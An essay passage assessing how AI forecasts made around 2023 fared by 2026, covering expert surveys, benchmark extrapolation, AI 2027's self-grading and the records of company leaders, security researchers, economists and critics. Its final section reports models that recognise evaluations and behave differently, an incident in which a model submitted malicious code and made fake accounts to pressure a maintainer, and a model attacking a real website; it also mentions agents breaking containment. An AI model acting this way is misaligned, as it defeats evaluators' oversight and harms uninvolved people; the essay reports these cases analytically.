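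The later surveys look worse. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents collectively gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Some change was reasonable, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, but a forecast that moves 48 years in one year isn't much use for planning. The shorter-range answers were more sensible. Richard Korzekwa and colleagues reported that respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website, or fine-tune a language model, by 2028, and coding agents can very probably do both already.

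In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carried a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*.

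A median of 2054, about 30 years away, allows for an earlier date, but it implies only about a 4% chance in the first 21 months if the chance is the same every year. Specialists questioned a year later were less wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven problems by 2040. Part of the difference arises because this question also counted substantial help, which is easier than solving a problem.

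#### Todd's comparison

The panel that Murphy and colleagues described also supplied many of the forecasts in Todd's October 2026 review. Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, was on the panel.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
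| Length of tasks models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most: not large | Not large |

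The superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and AI experts were somewhat closer. The groups ranked in the same order in the 2022 tournament, which asked different questions and took place with three fewer years of evidence. Company leaders erred slightly in the opposite direction. Todd had an interest in finding that sceptics were wrong, but also reported personal misses and thought a forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue might prove too high.

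A panel's median can hide useful disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Their forecasts were much closer to actual performance than the median was, though apparently still too cautious.

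#### A crowd that did better

Some crowds predicted benchmarks well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on an online survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast the best scores of 2025 at around the start of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The crowd expected 88% on a test of fixing software, which was 7 points too high, and 62% on a test of hacking, which was 20 points too low. From the explanations people gave, Epoch thought some of them had missed on hacking because they judged the test by how hard it seemed instead of extrapolating from past scores.

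Half of these people expected machines to do every task better than human workers by 2030. That makes them unusual, but it doesn't explain their accuracy, because those who gave later dates were just as accurate. Forecasting only one year ahead probably helped their accuracy more.

They predicted revenue and public opinion less accurately than test results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

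#### AI 2027's grades

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, used trend lines, war games and comments from experts to write a detailed story about the years up to 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked how well events had kept up with the story in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. In the story, for example, a company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after six months, so the pace was roughly a third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule.

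Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, an event the story placed 21 months after publication would happen after 28 months.

The grade depends on several choices. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 65%, while averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% from the start. The published chart of time horizons also contained an error, and progress ran at 66% of the pace on that chart but 104% of the pace in the model behind it.

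Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, but they had published precise numbers in advance, which limits how generous they could be. The scenario described the year they thought most likely, and their median dates were later, so they expected events to fall somewhat behind it. Many readers dismissed the scenario as science fiction. It did run ahead of events, but by much less than the researchers' median date for a Millennium problem lagged behind them.

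### Why base rates worked for jobs and not for benchmarks

The recent past is an excellent guide to many social statistics. Steinhardt's lecture notes *Forecasting Zeroth and First Order* give the example of deportations from the United States, which numbered 332,227 in 2016 and 337,287 two years into a new administration that had promised far more. Employment is similar because it depends on decisions by millions of employers, workers and customers, most of whom do roughly what they did last year. Forecasters could therefore correctly predict no large effect on jobs by 2026 without knowing anything about AI.

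Benchmarks are different because their designers usually make them too hard for current models. Scores start low, then rise as developers improve their models with rapidly growing amounts of money and computing power, so last year's score is a poor forecast of this year's. Forecasters chose the wrong base rate, and a better one would have been how long earlier benchmarks took to reach their ceiling. Leading benchmarks often do so within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

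An Open Philanthropy analysis of earlier crowd forecasts about AI supports the view that the bias is specific to benchmarks. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and were about right or slightly too high on economic indicators.

This success with slow outcomes calls for some caution, since a forecast of "no change" scores well every year until the change comes. Steinhardt's example is the coronavirus in February 2020. Few people then would have said that case numbers would stay the same, but most didn't apply the trend to daily life and still expected the world in late March to look much as it did in mid-February. Forecasters who expect rapid progress in AI and stable employment could be making the same mistake. They might also be right. Someone who saw Tesla's revenue growing by 50% a year would have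 been right not to expect the company to become half of the American economy.

Steinhardt left his students to work out which forecast to trust when the trend in one quantity implies a change in another that has been stable. It probably helps to ask how the first quantity affects the second. Rising infections fill hospital beds within weeks, and this doesn't depend on people adopting anything. The improvement behind a model's better mathematics score affects employment only after companies have built products, customers have bought them and managers have reorganised the work.

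AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard tournament questions, but researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to less familiar questions.

### When a trend line breaks

Some trends run into a limit, as test scores do at 100%. In early 2020, coronavirus cases doubled about every four and a half days, a rate that would have infected everyone on Earth within four months. Steinhardt thought people usually underestimate how long trends last. He guessed that Tesla's revenue trend would continue for about five years, but revenue grew by only about 19% in 2023 and 1% in 2024.

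Forecasters also often expect a limit too soon. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* contrasts two cases. The air speed record stopped rising when the last new kind of engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h and nobody wanted to pay for a better one. But in countries with falling birth rates, United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that the rates would level off, and they kept falling. AI progress will surely slow down eventually, but predicting when requires identifying the limit and estimating how far away it is.

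One candidate is computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of the computing power developers use. If that is correct, halving the growth rate of computing power would make time horizons double every 7.2 months instead of the recent 3.6.

So far, AI trends have more often sped up than slowed down. The 421 forecasters underestimated revenue partly because many of them projected two- or threefold growth a year, and it grew nearly fivefold in 2025. Todd wasn't sure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was too slow. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo similarly cut his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4. That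 change raises the implied growth over a year from about 4.5 times to 8 times.

Extrapolating a trend may not help predict the event people care about, even if the trend continues. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted to predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They had been extrapolating time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon would be long enough, and perhaps no horizon would be. They now prefer to extrapolate measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers.

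Some abilities have no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation works well for tasks that models can already do to some extent, but much less well for those they can't do at all. The number of Millennium problems that AI had solved was zero every year until 2026, so extrapolating would have predicted zero again. Todd could use a related trend, FrontierMath scores, but he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having original ideas. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

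## Forecasting by argument: company leaders, security researchers, economists and critics

Most claims about AI risk in early 2023 were based on arguments about how a model works, what a laboratory planned to release, which tasks a machine could do, or how the public had treated earlier technologies, rather than on polls or trend lines. Researchers had already studied how well such arguments tend to predict events.

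### Two earlier studies of forecasters

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database going back to 1950. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is evidence against a popular theory that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

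These results are weaker than they look. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year by himself, and had to interpret phrases such as "during this century" to do so. Experts and non-experts can also favour the same dates without being equally accurate, and most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived.

The study is more useful on when to trust experts. They do well when they get quick feedback, repeat similar tasks and can break a problem into parts. They also find it much easier to predict "grind", meaning steady work by many people, than "insight". Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought nobody could sensibly estimate when it would arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a 2014 follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, examined five cases in detail and found that experts were generally overconfident.

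Dan Luu's 2022 review of futurists started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Luu put the accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. An admirer had credited Kurzweil with 86%, citing the same list of predictions that Luu marked, so the score depends heavily on who does the marking. Holden Karnofsky, who judged past futurists more kindly in Cold Takes, pointed out that there is no clear numerical standard for good accuracy.

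The worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything. Kurzweil, for example, expected progress to accelerate in almost every field. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, when the American figure was 0.2 years. He predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. More accurate forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge (50% accuracy) and Microsoft's early leaders, knew their field in depth.

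Luu admitted a serious weakness in this comparison. The Wikipedia list had produced no good forecasters, so Luu chose the better ones from memory, and any group of successful people will have something in common, even if they were only lucky. The economist Bryan Caplan scored highest. He was right 100% of the time, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims, which is a good way to win bets but gives little idea of what will happen instead.

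The best way to understand the arguments of 2023 is probably to look at which of its beliefs each group could check quickly and which it had to wait years to check.

| Group | What it can check quickly | What takes much longer to check |
|---|---|---|
| Security researchers | Whether an attack works | Whether criminals use it, and how much damage they do |
| Company leaders | How good their next model is | Whether customers reorganise their work around it |
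| Economists who count tasks | Whether a model can do a task | How many people employers need |
| Critics of AI claims | Whether people use a product, and what for | Whether a slow effect is building up |

### Security researchers

Security researchers expected prompt injection to persist because the design of a language model doesn't let it reliably separate its user's instructions from other text it reads. This argument doesn't depend on how fast models improve or which company leads, and a researcher can test it in an afternoon.

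Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such arguments by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the prediction would still hold. If Google had released the first popular chatbot, or GPT-4 had come out a year later, prompt injection would still exist. Predictions about how hard jailbreaking would be fail this test, because the difficulty depends on how much each company spends on safeguards. This matches the record, since researchers were right that the attacks would persist but too pessimistic about the best defences.

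A design flaw also doesn't show who will exploit it. Criminals have their own habits and costs, and often have easier ways to make money. A researcher who demonstrates that an assistant can leak someone's email has shown that the attack is possible, but still has to guess who, if anyone, will use it. Security researchers have no special expertise in predicting that, although their technical results can make their predictions sound more certain than they are.

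### Company leaders

Company leaders know about AI systems that outsiders haven't seen. The model behind ChatGPT had finished training early in 2022, so OpenAI's staff could study it for months before the public saw it. A leader's forecast of what AI will do in six months may therefore partly describe a system that already exists.

Company leaders also benefit from their own forecasts. Predictions of powerful AI attract investors and staff, and warnings about it can make a company look important and responsible. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging a non-expert's argument as if it came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. This is good advice for dealing with famous names, but it also means ignoring the leaders' inside information, which is the main reason to listen to them. Dario Amodei's forecast about biological weapons relied on a study whose details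 he offered to senators only in private, so the public had to take his word for it.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala thought that chief executives were generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, but the executives they had in mind were mostly commenting on a field they didn't work in. Todd was more positive about the leaders of AI companies, based on their forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026. Todd judged these forecasts slightly too optimistic, but thought that someone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

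Todd's rule is hard to apply to 2023, when leaders were usually talking about periods of years. The rule could mean that their forecasts come true up to a year late, or that they take up to three times as long. Both readings allow 18 months for a six-month forecast, but they give different limits for longer ones.

| Forecast from 2023 | Latest original date | If up to a year late | If up to three times as long |
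|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman: hallucinations largely eliminated | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 | December 2027 |
| Sam Altman: people stop talking about hallucinations | June 2025 | June 2026 | June 2029 |
| Emad Mostaque: most outsourced junior coders in India gone | July 2025 | July 2026 | July 2029 |
| Amodei: models could supply all the missing knowledge for a biological attack | July 2026 | July 2027 | July 2032 |

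The first three forecasts still fail with an extra year. If the time is tripled, nobody can show that any of the four was wrong before the end of 2027. The rule is therefore useful for short forecasts but almost useless for long ones.

The subject of a forecast seems to matter as well as how far ahead it looks. Amodei expected a model that could converse like an educated person within two or three years, and he was right. Suleyman and Altman predicted the end of a stubborn defect, and Mostaque predicted what other companies would do with their staff. Inside knowledge helps most in predicting what the next model will be able to do. Four or five forecasts are too few to establish this, but it is what one would expect given the feedback these people get.

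OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved deserves more weight than a prediction that would help it raise money, because the admission goes against its own interest. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Such independence is hard to achieve, since Sarma and colleagues themselves used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft of their study, which they then checked and revised.

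### Economists who started from tasks

Experts usually judge a problem better when they break it into parts. Eloundou and colleagues did this with jobs in 2023, and it worked fairly well. Their exposure scores later helped researchers find the occupations where young workers were falling behind.

But the parts add up to an estimate of what AI could do, and the method doesn't estimate when. Eloundou and colleagues mostly left predicting job losses from exposure to others, who often assumed that exposed work would disappear.

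Geoffrey Hinton had made the same leap in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but it has also hired 55% more radiologists, according to Prospect. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. One hospital group's hiring doesn't show what happened to the whole profession, and Mayo might have hired even more people without AI, but a young doctor who had followed Hinton's advice would still have given up a good career.

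Other economists, including Paul Krugman, reasoned from how long businesses had taken to make use of electricity and computers. Their employment forecasts have been more accurate so far. Their method depends on AI resembling those technologies in how long businesses take to make use of it, which is also the main claim of some of the best-known critics.

### Critics and "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed their objections to the pause letter into a general theory. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. First someone invents a method, such as the LLM. Then companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. They argued that each stage has its own speed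 limit, and that a better model directly speeds up only the beginning of the process. They called this their median expectation and gave no probabilities.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), a reply to readers, argued that people confuse releasing a feature with using it. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

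The first of these examples can also count against their theory. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the thinking model automatically, and use of it rose dramatically. Much of the delay had come from people ignoring the menu for selecting a model. Some barriers to adoption, such as medical licensing or a company's old software, are much harder to remove, and the theory's usefulness depends on how well it distinguishes them from the easy ones.

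Narayanan and Kapoor did change their minds about why AI seemed to be spreading unusually fast. They had blamed a cognitive bias, but came to think the feeling had a real cause. In their view, new abilities now reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

#### Their record on social effects

The two were right that AI would not transform the 2024 elections, and the absence of mass job losses by 2026 fits their theory. Their September 2025 guide listed election manipulation among widely predicted risks that had not materialised. That claim looks weaker given how much American campaigns spent on AI-generated ads a year later, although nobody knows whether the ads changed many votes.

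They don't claim to predict social effects in detail, and wrote that the effects of AI in three to five years were "anyone's guess" even if the technology stopped improving. They think capabilities are easier to predict, and cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like", which was remarkably accurate about the technology. Kokotajlo conceded that its predictions about society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

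This makes the critics' good record on social effects less impressive. Like Caplan, they scored well largely by doubting other people's dramatic predictions. They were right to doubt most of them, but a reader who relied on the critics would have had little warning of the effects that did occur.

#### Their record on capability

Critics did worse on claims about what AI would be able to do. In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, Gary Marcus said that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy", according to Todd. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after Schmidt's forecast.

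Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoided this mistake, because their theory allows for rapid progress. They warned readers not to become more sympathetic to the theory after a disappointing model, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. However, they thought AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

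Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had never selected people for their scores in forecasting contests, so there was no reason to think humans were close to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was about trained teams with good data and simple software, not unaided brains. They argued that such a team can get close to the best accuracy possible, and that enormous amounts of extra calculation add little, unlike in chess.

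Both predictions looked doubtful by late 2026. AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, and they were much better than professional canvassers at raising donations. Neither result quite refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. The forecasting result doesn't show that AI clearly outperforms a well-equipped team, and giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect advances in AI to improve human performance. If the human team may use the best AI available, AI can hardly beat it, so the prediction can hardly fail. A fair test would have to limit the team to the simple tools they originally specified.

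In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics in general of a "shell game", in which they promise to reconsider once AI does some dramatic thing, then name another when it does. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment to hack websites, and AI solving a Millennium problem. He writes that both had happened by September 2026.

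The accusation fits Marcus better than it fits Narayanan and Kapoor, who said in advance that a breakthrough wouldn't change their view. Narayanan was still making their case in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). But if no new ability would disprove their theory, it needs another test. They have offered part of one, accepting that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself in a continuing loop. They also helped write a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). If unreliability keeps agents out of important jobs, their theory would be supported if reliability rose rapidly without wider use, and weakened if wider use soon followed.

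### What the 2023 lists left out

A hit rate covers only the risks that somebody named. A forecaster who names ten risks and is right about eight scores 80%, even if they missed twenty others. The open letters and forecasts of early 2023 barely mentioned at least two problems that became important by 2026.

#### Self-harm and delusion

In August 2022 Marcus wrote that 2023 would bring a death tied to a chatbot, a prediction *WIRED* published that December. In early 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after about six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on a freely available model, GPT-J. His widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations. Marcus wrote that nobody could fully establish the cause, that the man had already been vulnerable, and that there might be hundreds or thousands more such incidents.

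The forecast held up, since it required only that people connect a death with a chatbot. Marcus ranked this danger below misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs. He may still be right about the order, though by late 2026 it had led to far more legal action than he might have expected. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

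Counting cases can't show how much harm chatbots do. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so among a billion users there would be about 90,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, there would be about 900 more deaths a year, too few to stand out in national statistics. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used chatbots in different ways, or the same product before and after a safety change.

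Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot reinforces someone's false beliefs, had surprised most observers. They linked it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Many people, including them, had expected chatbots to affect mental health, but mostly by analogy with social media.

There was a clue in February 2023, when Microsoft explained Bing's strange behaviour by saying that long conversations could lead the model to mirror the user's tone. Most people took the episode to be about what the machine might want. Few asked what months of such mirroring would do to someone who was lonely or unwell, and none of the four kinds of reasoning led naturally to that question. Security researchers look for an attacker, and there was none. Economists look for a task, and critics had concentrated on what strangers would do to the public with AI.

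#### Models that recognise tests

The other neglected problem is that if a model can tell it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not show how it behaves elsewhere. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described an AI that behaves well only while it is weak. But neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement mentioned this problem, and the letter's proposals relied on outside auditors being able to check systems.

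By 2026, models' suspicion that they were being tested was a practical difficulty for evaluators. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. For example, a model might misbehave in 10% of situations it thinks are real, but only 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of tests, testers will see it misbehave about 1.4% of the time (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%) and underestimate the problem by a factor of about seven.

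Those misbehaviour rates are invented, and suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. The institute got a chance to check this in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved or may only have recognised the exercise.

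Models can also mistake reality for a test, as Claude did when it attacked a real company's website.
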